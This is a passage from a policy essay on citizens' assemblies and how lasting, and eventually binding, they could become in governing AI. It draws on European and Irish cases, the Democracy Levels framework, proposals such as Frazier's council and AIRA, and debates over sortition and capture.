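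The closure most relevant to AI is an older one, that of the Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the mid-1980s to assess new technologies and encourage public debate about them. In the Board's consensus conferences, a small panel of laypeople prepared over two weekends, wrote the questions and then put them to experts in public over several days. The panel wrote a report by itself and presented it to politicians and the press. Panels considered genetic engineering, food irradiation and electronic surveillance, often while politicians were still deciding how to regulate them. After the first conference, in 1987, parliament excluded research on genetically modified animals from a public biotechnology programme.

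The board outlasted changes of government in 1993 and 2001, and had its own law from 1995. In late 2011 a new centre-left government removed its grant from the 2012 budget, and parliament repealed the law. The organisation became a private non-profit foundation and continued to run public panels for paying clients. Its staff and methods survived, but Denmark no longer had a publicly funded body whose job was to put new technologies before a lay panel and report to parliament.

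The Danish case shows that right-wing parties aren't the only ones that close such bodies, and that a long record and international admiration don't protect an institution whose budget comes up for a vote every year.

### How many have survived a change of power

Five of the models in the Luxembourg study have clearly faced a new coalition or majority since 2024. East Belgium's dialogue and the Brussels climate assembly have continued to meet. The mixed committees in Brussels and Wallonia exist only in the rules, and the Bundestag's assemblies have lost their staff unit.

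That makes two out of five, but the figure depends on the definitions. If survival means that the legal basis is still in place, the mixed committees count too, and four of the five have survived. If a change of power means that the leading party lost office, East Belgium is excluded, leaving one out of four.

Even if the definitions were settled, five cases would be too few to estimate a survival rate. If two of the five survived, the 95% confidence interval would be about 5% to 85%, assuming the cases were a random sample. They are not, because four are Belgian and faced elections on the same day, and three of those four had Ecolo as their main sponsor. A single good result for Ecolo might have kept all three active.

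Several other bodies are too new to count, or have existed under only one governing party. Researchers may also have missed bodies that closed quietly. Rikki Dean, a political scientist at the University of Southampton, told Swissinfo that researchers in his field concentrate on the best cases and know little about failure.

### Why some bodies last

A founding law helps most when it obliges somebody to act. Reuchamps believes that East Belgium's dialogue is safe beyond the next election because the decree makes the assemblies compulsory. A government that wanted to end them would have to repeal the decree in public, while the majorities in Brussels and Wallonia could end theirs by doing nothing. The two Brussels models also suggest that an obligation to act helps, though the climate assembly also had a budget and an agency supporting it.

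But a parliament can repeal any ordinary law, as Denmark's did. Some laws also have a weak legal basis. *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (Clarenne 2023) describes the constitutional framework for East Belgium's dialogue as uncertain. Belgium's Council of State, which reviews draft laws, objected even to the name "mixed committees" because it suggested that citizens and elected members had equal standing, so Brussels and Wallonia officially call them "deliberative committees".

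Research from outside western Europe also gives little support for relying on law alone. Fiket and colleagues summarise a study of three Latin American institutions, which found that links to the rest of the political system mattered more than formal rules. They also summarise a study of Hungary, where official status did not guarantee that participation worked. In Italy, a legal requirement to hold public debates on large construction projects made the debates more professional but also turned them into an administrative routine.

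Cross-party support seems to matter at least as much as law. East Belgium had unanimous support, while Geneva had a majority against it. However, parties can support the idea without creating an institution. In March 2023 Luxembourg's deputies voted 55 to 5 for a motion on formalising citizen participation, but two and a half years later the country had a feasibility study and no standing assembly.

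Support is also becoming harder to get. Dean says people increasingly see citizens' assemblies as a left-wing cause. If conservative voters decline their invitations, the members will be less representative, which gives conservative politicians a better reason to object. An assembly on AI might avoid this for a while because worries about AI don't yet follow party lines closely, but it would lose that advantage if one party made it a campaign promise.

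El Herfi and colleagues conclude that models driven by a government are more exposed to political change than those driven by a parliament. This makes sense because a parliament includes the opposition, which may be in power after the next election. Brussels is an exception, since the government's assembly is still active and parliament's committees are not. The committees in both Brussels and Wallonia stopped once their main sponsor had gone into opposition, even though they were part of parliament.

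Cost explains less about why assemblies end than politicians' statements suggest. Each standing body costs little compared with its government's budget. Opponents who call an assembly too expensive probably mean that they expect little from it. Vorarlberg's long record suggests that low cost still helps, because nobody has a reason to look for savings in a cheap council. However, the same party has led Vorarlberg throughout, so its councils have also had political continuity.

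Tiredness among participants has changed how standing bodies work, but there is no sign that it has closed any. East Belgium's council had trouble with attendance during the pandemic and took time to establish a regular turnover of members. Paris shortened its terms, and Magali Plovie, a former president of the French-speaking Brussels parliament, has proposed a right to take time off work, modelled on jury service. Geneva cancelled its assembly even though a thousand people were waiting to take part.

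The structure of the state may also matter. Fiket and colleagues report a comparison by Veri and Stojanović, who found that federal countries, which have many centres of decision-making, produce more lasting regional assemblies than centralised ones. Belgium, Austria and Germany fit this pattern. This is a problem for assemblies on advanced AI, because standing assemblies do best in regions and cities, which have little authority over the companies that develop the models.

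### Designing an AI assembly to last

A national government that wanted a standing assembly on AI could copy the useful parts of these models. The law should require an assembly at fixed intervals, such as every year, rather than merely permit one. It should give the budget for several years at a time to an office that no single minister controls. A council of former members could choose most of the topics, and parliament could choose the rest so that politicians get advice they need. If a government leaves office before it has responded to an assembly, the duty to respond should pass to the next government.

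A determined majority could still close the assembly under such a law, but it would have to do so openly. The government would also need the main opposition parties to agree before the first lottery, even if they demanded a narrower remit in return. A remit limited to the release of dangerous models, which all parties can support, is better than a broad one that disappears after an election.

An AI company has no opposition party to satisfy, but its panels are less secure than any of these bodies because management can end them without a vote. The company could make them more secure by signing a contract with an independent organisation and paying for several years in advance. The contract could also require the company to publish its reasons if it withdrew.

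A permanent assembly that meets every year risks becoming a routine source of approval for its convenor. According to Fiket and colleagues, Petit and Oleart observed the EU's panels on technology, including AI, and described them as "citizenwashing", believing that the European Commission used them to make its policies look more legitimate. An independent review every few years, with the power to recommend closure, would make it harder to keep an assembly running for appearances.

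People in Central Oregon, in the United States, are making an early attempt to build a standing assembly outside government. After the region's first assembly, they founded a non-profit, the Central Oregon Civic Action Project, with a network of more than a dozen civic, education and business organisations. MacDonald-Nelson and colleagues report that its second assembly, due to begin in December 2026, will consider how to manage the effects of AI. The public helped to choose the subject through an online consultation, and the project planned seven community meetings to narrow it down. A single politician cannot end the project, but public authorities are not obliged to continue it.

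## Whether advisory assemblies gain binding power

An assembly can last for years without gaining any power, as Vorarlberg's councils, which still only advise, have shown. Some other standing assemblies have won more say over their topics or wording, but elected politicians can still reject whatever they propose. Anyone who accepts advisory assemblies as a step toward binding ones therefore needs a reason to expect that binding power will follow, and a way to tell when an assembly is ready for it.

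### A scale from L0 to L5

Ovadya and colleagues describe the stages in their Democracy Levels framework, which is modelled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. Just as a car's level depends on how much of the driving its software does, an organisation's level depends on how many of five jobs it has handed to a democratic process: informing a decision, specifying it, making it binding, starting the process, and setting the rules for all of this. They call the body that gives up the power the "unilateral authority", which can be a company, a regulator or anyone else who can decide alone within some area.

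The paper traces a rule about AI persuasion through the levels. The same can be done for the 60-day waiting period in the earlier remit on dangerous cyber capability, during which security teams in essential services have a model before the public does. In this table, the government is the authority.

| Level | What happens to the 60-day rule |
|---|---|
| L0, unilateral | Ministers choose a waiting period, or none, without asking an assembly |
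| L1, informs | An assembly recommends 60 days. Ministers may adopt 60, 30 or nothing |
| L2, specifies | The assembly writes a rule that officials can apply as it stands. It takes effect unless ministers amend or veto it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3, binding | The rule takes effect and ministers have no veto. They can set it aside only if a procedure agreed beforehand finds it infeasible, for example because it is unlawful |
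| L4, initiates | A binding assembly meets automatically whenever a testing body reports a model with the stated capability |
| L5, metagovernance | Democratic bodies, with checks on one another, also decide when such assemblies meet and how they work |

The step from L1 to L2 leaves the government with a veto but reverses the effect of doing nothing. If ministers are busy or can't agree, a recommendation lapses at L1 but becomes the rule at L2. A government bound by an assembly's decisions can still avoid an unwelcome one by never convening the assembly, and the step to L4 removes that option.

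The scale has no separate level for a duty to respond. East Belgium has such a duty, but its assemblies are still at L1 because nothing they recommend takes effect by default. The scale also measures only how much power has moved, and it applies to one class of decisions at a time. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company that puts its release decisions at L2 and the rules for its models' behaviour at L4. The release decisions could easily matter more, despite their lower level.

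"Unilateral authority" fits a company better than a democratic government, whose ministers answer to a parliament and to courts. An assembly's rule might bind ministers while parliament remained free to repeal it. Any claim that a decision is binding should specify whom it binds.

### The paper's conditions for moving up

Ovadya and colleagues list 13 conditions, in three groups, that an authority should examine before it hands over more power.

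Six concern the quality of the process. Members should represent the public both when they propose options and when they vote. They need the relevant facts, including some that only the authority or powerful companies hold, and enough time to consider them. Their decision should be specific enough to carry out. The process should withstand low turnout, manipulation and false claims of manipulation, and outsiders should be able to follow and verify it.

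Three conditions concern the authority's ability to delegate. It must fit the process into its own work, commit publicly to the result, and have the legal or technical means to bind itself. The last four concern trust. The public must know about the process and be willing to take part, the people affected must accept it, and somebody with influence must watch whether the authority keeps its word.

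An organiser can record all this on a "democratic system card", modelled on the documents that developers publish about their AI systems. The card ends with a judgement about the highest level of power the process can be trusted with. A separate set of questions helps the authority decide whether a higher level is worth having, given how quickly the authority needs to act, the cost, and how much it would gain from public acceptance. According to the paper, the moral case is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders, they can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. One of its examples is choosing the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

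These conditions are sensible, but most of the questions on the card begin with "to what extent", and the paper doesn't say what extent is enough. A convenor that prefers to keep its veto could always say that the public isn't yet aware enough. An assembly may also fail some of the conditions, including trust, because it is only advisory. People decline invitations partly because they expect nothing to come of an assembly, and journalists have little reason to cover one whose report ministers can shelve.

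### Ireland's referendums

Supporters of starting with advisory assemblies can point to Ireland. Its constitutional convention had 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and 79% of members who voted wanted the constitution to allow same-sex marriage. The government held a referendum in May 2015, and 62% of voters approved the change. In 2017, 64% of members who voted in the next assembly wanted abortion to be lawful without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee considered the assembly's recommendations, and 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in May 2018.

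The first success probably helped the second assembly get a harder subject, but it did not bring more power. Ireland has held six such bodies since 2012, counting one on local government in Dublin, and ministers and parliament have always decided which recommendations to take up. On the day of the marriage vote, the government also held a vote on the convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, which 73% rejected. The convention's proposal to lower the voting age to 16 never reached a ballot.

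The two famous referendums don't show that the assemblies caused the change either. Polls had found majority support for same-sex marriage before the convention discussed it, and the government that set up the convention put the subject on its agenda. The assemblies may have mattered most by showing nervous politicians that ordinary people could discuss the question calmly and reach a clear answer. That influence depended on ministers who were willing to be persuaded.

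An assembly on gender equality recommended replacing the constitution's reference to a woman's "life within the home" with wording that would oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care, at home and in the wider community. The government proposed only that the state would "strive" to support care within families. In the March 2024 referendums, nearly 74% of voters rejected the government's wording, and 68% rejected a companion amendment on the definition of the family.

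Voters never saw the members' version of the care clause, and some opponents thought the government's promise too weak, so the result can't show how the original would have done. Critics of assemblies can still fairly say that the process did not produce a proposal the public wanted. The result does show a drawback of L1 that advocates of caution tend to overlook: the convenor can rewrite a proposal, lose the vote, and leave the assembly with part of the blame.

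### British Columbia and the later French conventions

British Columbia avoided that problem by putting the members' own proposal on the ballot. This arrangement is hard to place on the scale, because the proposal would bind the government only if enough voters approved it. It won a majority in 77 of the 79 districts but fell just short of the required 60% of votes.

A failure of that kind is little evidence against the assembly, since most voters backed its proposal. However, the case is weak evidence for a gradual approach, because the province gave the power to its first citizens' assembly at the start, rather than after a period of advisory work. The power also did not spread much afterwards. Ontario copied the design, with the same 60% threshold, and in 2007 only 37% of its voters supported the assembly's proposal. When British Columbia voted again on its assembly's system in 2009, support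 fell to 39%. No province appears to have given an assembly control of a ballot question since.

France's national conventions have moved away from drafting laws, the opposite of what gradualists expect. Members of the climate convention drafted laws under a presidential promise to pass them on unfiltered. The second convention, with 184 members, considered the end of life in 2022 and 2023. At a meeting of its governance committee, a senior representative of the host chamber said that the prime minister had asked a clear question that needed a simple answer, and that trying to write a law had already caused frustration. The third convention began in 2025 with the warning "You are not going to write the law."

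Meanwhile, the organic law of 2021 had given national conventions a legal basis, which made them more secure as an institution. But their members lost the task of drafting laws, most likely because officials concluded from the climate convention that they had promised too much.

The subject may also have made a difference. Whether to permit assisted dying is a yes-or-no question, whereas a package of climate measures has to be drafted. About three-quarters of the second convention's members favored permitting assisted dying, and in May 2025 the National Assembly passed a bill to allow it, though the Senate still had to consider the bill. The second convention may therefore have had at least as much influence as the first, despite having less to draft. The French sequence can show that a convenor may respond to a disappointing experiment by asking the next assembly for less, and that nothing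 in the advisory relationship prevents this.

Ovadya and colleagues grade two AI companies, which adds a little more evidence. They place Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for rulings on individual posts but at L1 for its broader policy opinions, so its power over posts has not extended to policy. They say Anthropic's experiment with principles written by the public arguably moved the company from L0 to L1, and could have reached L2 if the company had settled beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's text. Judging by how Anthropic wrote its January 2026 constitution, it seems to have returned to L0, or close to it, in deciding its principles.

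In none of these cases did an assembly begin by advising and later receive binding power over the same subject. There are too few cases to show that this can't happen, and most of the convenors never tried to grant that power. But people who call the advisory stage a first step are making a prediction that little evidence supports so far.

### Two ways advice could affect power

In the hopeful account, advisory assemblies gain binding power gradually. Organisers and officials learn how to run an assembly, the results improve, and politicians and the public come to trust the method as a result. Each recommendation that a government adopts also sets a precedent, so ignoring the next one needs more explanation. Eventually somebody proposes making the decisions binding, and the convenor agrees.

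The last step is the doubtful one, because a convenor that is pleased with an assembly's advice can keep taking it without giving up its veto. It needs a reason to prefer being bound, and Ovadya and colleagues suggest a few. A company or government that can't overrule an assembly can show a rival or a distrustful public that its commitment is sincere. It can also resolve a dispute that its own staff can't settle. Politicians may want someone else to take a decision that would lose them votes, which was part of the appeal of an assembly on abortion. As with the company panels, these motives are weaker when the decision could prevent a developer from releasing a profitable product.

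The opposite account is that advisory assemblies take the place of binding ones. A convenor gets credit for listening without giving up any power. Campaigners who might have demanded a law instead spend a year preparing evidence and following up recommendations, and the pressure eases. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a related argument about AI using Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of citizen participation". The ladder runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top, and treats consultation as a form of tokenism. Mushkani and colleagues report that AI projects rarely get beyond informing or consulting people, and warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites the public in without giving it real power. They argue from theory and nine case studies and don't measure whether consultation weakens the demand for something stronger.

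Ireland's record fits this second account fairly well, since successful advisory assemblies led to more advisory assemblies. But the record is equally consistent with the possibility that hardly anyone in Ireland wanted binding ones.

Disappointment could also increase demand for binding power. In Britain, the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* reports that the People's Panel that followed the Bletchley Park summit recommended a system in which experts and industry supply evidence and "government and citizens" then work together on decisions. Members of a purely advisory panel thus asked for a share in the decisions. But people who have just spent several days on a subject are likely to think their work should count, and they are a tiny group. In the French surveys of 2020, which covered the whole public, support for a permanent assembly with a veto over laws hardly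 changed. The climate convention therefore doesn't seem to have raised the demand for binding power much, or to have satisfied it.

A proper test would compare places that hold an advisory assembly with similar places that don't. Researchers would ask the public, campaigners and officials in both what powers such a body should have, before the assembly and again two years later. If demand for binding powers fell in the places with an assembly while ministers' willingness to grant them stayed the same, the advisory assembly would be acting as a substitute for a binding one. A country planning several regional assemblies on AI could run this comparison cheaply by choosing at random which regions go first.

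Until someone does that, the two accounts are about equally plausible as descriptions of public opinion. The second is more plausible as a description of how convenors behave, because power moves only if the convenor acts, and at L1 the convenor has no obligation to act. Supporters of gradual change should therefore want the later step written into the first agreement.

### Designs for AI that go beyond advice

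Frazier's council of 100 is the most practical of the existing proposals. Its members would choose the three model constitutions from texts submitted by developers, non-profits, universities and any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would test how models trained on each text behave. The three winning texts would stay in place for two years, after which a new council could keep, amend or replace them.

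The council's choice would bind the federal government as a customer. Agencies would buy only models that followed one of the three texts, and each contract would include a clause requiring this. Developers would have no legal duty to comply and could choose not to bid. Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business, and thinks that other large customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard. That may be right for most companies, but a leading developer can lose important government work and carry on. Transformer mentions that OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the US military's AI provider for classified systems after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

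A president could probably create much of the purchasing rule by executive order and changes to the procurement regulations. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's principles on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The next president could cancel such an order in a day. An Act of Congress could also create the rule and would be more durable, since repealing it takes another Act.

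Either version might conflict with the constitutional rules on who appoints people with significant federal authority, because members chosen by lottery are not appointed by the president or a department head. If, to fix this, an official had to approve the council's choice and could refuse, the design would drop from L3 to L2, or to L1 if the official needed no reason to refuse.

The menu is another weakness. If the three largest developers each submitted their current text and the council chose those three, all three could carry on as before. Even if the plan fully succeeded, the council would have no say over whether or when a developer releases a model.

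The Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA), a non-profit organisation proposed by Yale students in 2023, would rely on contracts with AI companies. It would have three parts. An assembly of 1,170 people drawn by lot from around the world would meet for two weeks and pass rules by a two-thirds majority. A committee of 25 would check whether companies comply and could fine them. Disputes over repeated violations would go to private arbitration, where each side names one arbitrator and those two choose a third.

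Arbitration would give the rules legal force. A company would agree in advance to accept the tribunal's rulings, and under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in 172 countries recognise such rulings. So AIRA could try to collect a fine in any of those countries where the company has assets, and no parliament would need to pass a law on AI first. Courts are used to enforcing awards of money, but they would probably be slower to enforce an order to keep a model off the market. The treaty also lets them refuse an award that conflicts with their country's public policy.

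But all of this would apply only to companies that sign. The students argue that companies will join because customers trust firms that follow outside rules, and because executives could stop taking the blame for hard ethical choices. Those are reasons to accept mild rules. If the assembly passed a costly one, a company could leave as soon as its contract allowed, so the notice period would matter more than the fines. The proposal is also inconsistent about how much power AIRA would have. In the section on jurisdiction, AIRA's role is repeatedly to "recommend" regulation, while later sections refer to legislation and sanctions. The committee with the power to punish would remain after each assembly disbanded, and its members would not be chosen by lot.

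AIRA bases its proposal for an enforceable system on Irish and French bodies that had only advisory power. Its French example is the convention on the end of life. For Ireland, it credits the assembly set up in 2016 with both the marriage and the abortion amendments, but the marriage vote took place in 2015 and followed the work of an earlier body.

Campaigners in Britain want to skip the advisory stage. After a march in London in February 2026, a coalition asked the government to "back binding Citizens' Assemblies on AI and implement their decisions", according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). It also called for a global pause on frontier research, so it already hopes for a particular answer. Pull the Plug promises to set up its own assembly if the government refuses. That assembly could publish its conclusions and attract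 attention, but nobody would have to follow them.

The campaign's demand doesn't specify what would make a decision binding. A minister's promise would not be enough, as the French members discovered. Parliament could pass an Act that requires ministers to turn an assembly's decision, within a stated remit, into regulations by a certain date. If ministers failed to do so, somebody could ask a court to order them to. Developers could also go to court to argue that a decision went beyond the remit. In Britain one Parliament can't bind the next, so even the strongest possible assembly could bind ministers only until a later Parliament repealed the Act by a simple majority.

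A British L2 would need less new procedure. Ministers already make many detailed rules that take effect unless either House of Parliament votes against them within a fixed period, usually 40 days, and the House of Commons hardly ever does. An Act could apply the same procedure to an assembly's rule on AI, which would then take effect unless Parliament vetoed it in a public vote.

There is little sign yet that a government would feel pressed to do either. Transformer estimates that about 300 people attended the London march at its peak, and notes that earlier movements with similar demands rarely made much progress. The UK Parliament petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* asked for an assembly whose recommendations the government "must enact". It closed after six months with 85 signatures, under 1% of the 10,000 needed for an official reply. Most petitions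 fail because few people hear of them, so the low count is better evidence of how well the campaign was organised than of public opinion.

Requests for advisory assemblies haven't succeeded quickly either. Davies (2024), in *UK Coalition for Public Deliberation on AI*, proposed holding a national assembly before March 2025 to set "a people's agenda" for AI legislation. More than a year after that date, the participants in the University of Edinburgh's event were still asking the government to set one up. Campaigners can reasonably answer that if asking for an advisory assembly gets nowhere, they may as well ask for a binding one. But they would be asking ministers to accept the first decision of a body that has never dealt with the subject, and people would be slow to forget any embarrassing mistake.

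### Criteria for moving up, and for moving back

A better agreement would start at L1 and set the terms of the next step in the same law or contract. Suppose a government plans three advisory assemblies, one a year, on the release of dangerous models, and agrees that a fourth will work at L2 if the first three meet certain conditions. The figures below are invented, and the parties would have to settle their own before the first lottery.

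| What to check | Evidence for moving up | Evidence for moving back |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The people who cast the final votes still meet the published quotas | Dropout leaves any group with under half its quota |
| Knowledge | Members beat a control group on factual questions by a margin set beforehand | Members fail to do so in two assemblies running |
| Usable decisions | Independent lawyers and engineers find that officials could apply 80% of the recommendations as written | Officials have to suspend two rules in a row because nobody can apply them |
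| Consistency | Two separate panels, given the same evidence and options, make the same choice every year | Later pairs of panels disagree twice running |
| Outside influence | An audit finds no undisclosed payments or contacts | An audit finds that a company or campaign bought or threatened members |
| The government's readiness | It has answered every recommendation on time, and the law already states the grounds for a veto | It misses the deadline for using its veto, or vetoes on grounds that the law doesn't allow |
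| Public acceptance | In a survey, half of those who dislike a result still accept the assembly's right to decide | The share falls below a third |

The consistency test shows why such details need working out in advance. If each panel picked one of three options at random, two panels would agree a third of the time. They would agree in at least two years out of three about 26% of the time, and in all three years about 4% of the time. Requiring agreement in all three years is worth it, even though assemblies will fail the test more often. Even then, two panels that heard the same one-sided briefing could agree and both be wrong, so this test can't replace the check on outside influence.

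The conditions test the government as well as the assemblies. If the assemblies do well but the government answers late, the government should bear the consequences. It would be perverse to leave the veto unrestricted because the government was late. Failure on that row should instead trigger a default, such as an unanswered recommendation taking effect after six months.

While the assembly is still advisory, ministers could state within 60 days of each recommendation whether they would have vetoed it at L2, and on which permitted ground. If they would have blocked two out of 20, they would give up little by moving to L2, and would find it hard to refuse after publicly reporting so few vetoes. If they would have blocked 15, either the assembly or the grounds for a veto would need attention before the government hands over power. A low count could also mean that members had stuck to uncontroversial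 proposals, so an outside reviewer should record how many of the recommendations would have changed what developers do.

Someone other than the convenor has to judge whether the assemblies have met the conditions. A national audit office could do this for a government, and an independent trustee could do it for a company. The move to L2 should then happen by default. If the auditor reports that the conditions have been met, the fourth assembly works at L2 unless parliament votes to stop it. British Columbia's experience suggests that people will respect a threshold set in advance even when the result is very close, though whoever sets the threshold can make it nearly impossible to reach.

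Moving back needs equally firm rules, or the convenor will use the first unpopular decision as an excuse. The grounds should concern the process, as they do in the table, and the same auditor should decide whether they apply. Disliking a result should never count. Nor should a rule that turns out badly, if the members weighed the evidence available at the time, because ministers make such mistakes without losing their powers. A move back would normally affect only the next assembly and leave earlier decisions standing. If there is proof that someone bribed the members, however, the rule they made should lapse while a new panel reconsiders the question.

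Finally, the return to L1 should end without a new law after, say, two advisory assemblies that meet the conditions. The higher level would then resume, so that one bad year doesn't end the arrangement for good.

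## Arguments for and against binding decisions by people chosen by lot

Setting conditions for a move to binding power makes sense only if binding power is worth having. Political theorists disagree about that, though they have mostly debated parliaments, not AI. Some want people chosen by lot to make law alongside elected politicians. A few want people chosen by lot to replace politicians, a system called "lottocracy". Some critics of both ideas still see a use for assemblies that only advise.

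### The case for giving them power

In *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero (2021) starts by arguing, as Downs did, that voters have little reason to study politics. They often don't know what their representative has done, and couldn't tell whether it was good for them or the country if they did. If politicians do what such voters want, they base policy on ignorance. If they don't, voters who aren't watching can't punish them, so politicians are free to serve the rich and powerful, which theorists call capture. A captured politician may be sincere, because powerful interests also influence which experts and evidence politicians hear.

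Guerrero would replace the general parliament with many legislatures that each handle one subject, such as farming or health. In his original design, quoted in The Dish's *Legislation By Lotto* (2014), each legislature has 300 members chosen by lot for three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. *Lottocracy* (Greene, 2026), a review of Guerrero's book of the same name, gives the number as 450 members. People chosen could decline, but Guerrero expects a significant salary and a sense of civic duty to persuade them to serve (Rutgers, *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*).

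His argument assumes that voters can't make up for their ignorance with shortcuts such as party labels, and that this ignorance is what allows capture. He has some evidence for both, including research finding that American policy mostly follows the highest earners when they disagree with everyone else. His argument also assumes that people chosen by lot would be harder to capture than politicians, but no legislature of this kind exists to test that.

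Hélène Landemore's best-known argument is that a large and varied group can judge better than a few clever individuals. Democracy Journal, in a review of her book *Politics Without Politicians*, illustrates this with a county fair where hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Many guesses were wrong, but the median was almost exactly right. The arithmetic is easier to see with averages. If θ is the true value, *s* is one person's guess and *c* is the average guess, then:

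(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s* − θ)² − average of (*s* − *c*)²

If a group's guess is the average of its members' guesses, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread (variance) of their guesses. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their average squared error is 700 and the spread is 600. The difference is 100, which is the squared error of the group's guess of 110. If a persuasive speaker had moved their guesses to 130, 140 and 150, the spread would have fallen to about 67 and the group's squared error would have risen to 1,600.

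The argument depends on members making different mistakes and honestly looking for the right answer. It also doesn't fit AI well. An assembly is best placed to answer questions like how long a developer should delay a risky release, and that has no true value to estimate, unlike the weight of an ox.

Landemore also argues that lotteries are more equal than elections, which favour people who stand out, usually through money, fame or connections. A lottery gives everyone the same chance to rule, but that chance is very small. If the United States had 20 legislatures of Guerrero's original size, they would need 2,000 new members a year, or 120,000 over 60 years, which is roughly one for every 2,000 adults. Nearly everyone would go through life without ruling, and without elections they could not vote for those who did. The disagreement is over whether an equal chance to rule is fairer than an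 equal vote for rulers.

Abizadeh (2020), in *Representation, Bicameralism, Political Equality, and Sortition*, proposes pairing an elected chamber with one chosen by lot, and would rebuild Canada's Senate in this way. He argues that elections let people act politically and hold representatives to account but work against equality and impartiality, while a lottery has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. His argument assumes that each chamber would make up for the other's faults. Bouricius (2018), in *Why Hybrid Bicameralism Is Not Right for Sortition*, supports lotteries but doubts this assumption. One common worry is that members chosen by lot would line up behind the existing parties.

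A more modest position avoids much of this dispute. Equality by Lot's *Mueller on Landemore* (2021) quotes a critic who would keep elections but use bodies chosen by lot where professional politicians have a conflict of interest, such as over their own salaries and election district boundaries. A developer deciding whether its own product is safe enough to sell has at least as clear a conflict. That supports taking the final decision away from the developer, though a regulator could make it instead of a body chosen by lot.

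### Obedience and accountability

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a binding minipublic would require everyone else to obey blindly. Members start out resembling the public, but then they hear evidence, question witnesses and change their minds, which is the reason for holding the assembly. By the end they may hold views that most people don't share, for reasons that most people haven't heard. Outsiders can't assume that they would have agreed after the same briefing, because if the members split 60 to 40, an outsider can't know which side they would have joined.

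People already defer to courts, and to parliaments whose bills they have never read. In *The Lottocratic Mentality*, Lafont and Nadia Urbinati see lottocracy as different because voters can remove a government if they dislike what it has done, but would have no formal way to punish members chosen by lot or to choose better ones. They could still criticise the members or march against them. Landa and Pevnick (2020) give a similar explanation in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*

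The objection that a binding assembly would take power from voters is weaker for AI than for lawmaking in general, because companies now make most decisions about releasing AI systems, and voters can't remove a company's board. The assembly would take no power from voters as long as parliament could still overrule it by passing a law. The objection is stronger if the assembly would replace a regulator who answers to an elected government.

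In *A Randomly Selected Chamber*, Vandamme and Verret-Hamelin apply Lafont's objection to advisory assemblies too. They cite her for the view that such assemblies' recommendations lack democratic legitimacy because only a few people take part, and do so outside the formal political system. They propose a permanent second chamber chosen by lot as a remedy. But advice compels nobody, so people outside the assembly are asked to obey blindly only when a minister treats a recommendation as settled because "the people" have spoken. If the minister instead explains the members' reasons and defends the decision as the government's own, voters can judge both the reasons and the decision.

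### Capture once a decision is worth money

Landa and Pevnick think binding bodies would be at least as easy to capture as elected ones. A politician who wants to be re-elected can't favour a donor too openly, but a member chosen by lot leaves at the end of the term regardless of how they behave, and has only one chance to profit from the position. An industry wouldn't need to make an explicit offer, because later members would notice if it gave good jobs to helpful former members.

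Resembling the public does little to make members act on its behalf, because once in office they have interests that the public lacks, such as raising their own pay or pleasing a future employer. Harsh penalties might deter misconduct, but they would also deter people from serving, and those who still accepted would probably be unusually drawn to risk or attention. Compulsory service would solve that problem, but Landa and Pevnick think it would restrict freedom too much.

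They also describe two trade-offs that any design faces. Long terms give lobbyists time to get to know members, while short terms leave members dependent on officials who know the subject better and will remain after the members leave. Giving the body great power makes it worth capturing, but giving it little power limits what it can do about the capture of others.

Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, worries more that the staff who train the members and set their agenda could steer them. Writing laws is an open-ended job that touches many subjects at once, so people new to it would need long training. Dividing the work by subject, as Guerrero proposes, doesn't avoid the problem of steering, because somebody must decide where one subject ends and another begins, and which deserves money first. AI would be especially hard to separate from other subjects, since it affects defence, energy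 and employment.

Bagg disagrees with Landa and Pevnick about how corruptible the members are. Bagg thinks people without political careers are less exposed to the subtle pressures that influence officials, leaving mainly bribes and threats, which are easier to police. Landa and Pevnick expect job offers to sway anyone. Both could be right about different bodies. Someone who served for three years in an AI legislature would get to know the companies and could easily end up working for one, while someone who served for a week on a single case would have much less to offer them.

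Guerrero's supporters can reply that elected politicians also take jobs with companies they once regulated. They could propose banning such jobs for members chosen by lot, but Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that similar rules might work for elected representatives, in which case the rules would be no reason to prefer a lottery. Landa and Pevnick concede that nobody can settle the comparison with data, because no lottocracy exists to study. They also compare a well-designed lottery with a well-designed electoral system, and many real electoral systems are worse than the one they describe. Their later book, *Representative Democracy* (Landa and Pevnick, 2025), extends the argument for elections.

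Advisory assemblies are also open to capture, to the extent that people act on their advice. If a government promised to adopt whatever members recommended, a lobbyist would have almost as much reason to influence them as if their decision were binding. Landa and Pevnick therefore want the public to treat an assembly's conclusion as useful but fallible evidence. The conclusion can inform politicians, strengthen a minority's case or expose a policy that serves special interests, without being binding.

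### How little a clean advisory record proves

The gradual plan relies on advisory assemblies to show that people chosen by lot can be trusted with power. These assemblies can provide a good deal of evidence about competence, since members have to understand the subject whether or not their decision binds, but very little about whether members would resist capture. As Landa and Pevnick argue, advisory panels behave well partly because so little depends on them. Even British Columbia's assembly, which controlled a ballot question, dealt with voting systems, where nobody could be sure who would win or lose. Companies also had little need to win over the members of the French climate convention.

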